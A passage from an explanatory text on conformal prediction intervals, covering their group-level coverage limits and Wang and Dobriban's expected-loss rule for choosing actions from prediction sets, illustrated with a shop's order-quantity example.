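But its guarantee also holds only across all cases together, not within each group. In the earlier example with two noise levels, such intervals cover only 40% of outcomes in the noisy group. With the same coverage, a shop with highly variable demand would exceed its supposed worst cost 60% of the time, even though the guarantee held across all shops. Kiyani and colleagues show how to extend the approach to groups the user names in advance.

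The guarantee also ignores how bad the remaining 5% of outcomes might be. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, address this by returning to expected loss. If a set covers 95% of outcomes at the input in question, the largest expected loss that an action could have is

worst loss inside the set + 0.05 × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

where the second term counts only if it is positive. The best action minimises this sum. In tests on medical diagnosis and other safety-critical decisions, their method reduced critical mistakes, with the largest gains where outcomes outside the set were especially costly.

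For the shop, the extra term changes nothing at a shortage cost of 9, but it changes the order greatly once shortages cost more than 19 times as much as surpluses. Suppose the ratio is 50 and demand can never exceed 300. The shop would order about 138 units under the policy based only on the interval, and about 294 under Wang and Dobriban's. Someone who knew that demand was normally distributed would order the 98th percentile, about 141 units. Wang and Dobriban's policy leads to a larger order because it assumes no knowledge of how demand is distributed above the interval's upper bound, and the size of that order depends almost entirely on the assumed maximum of 300.
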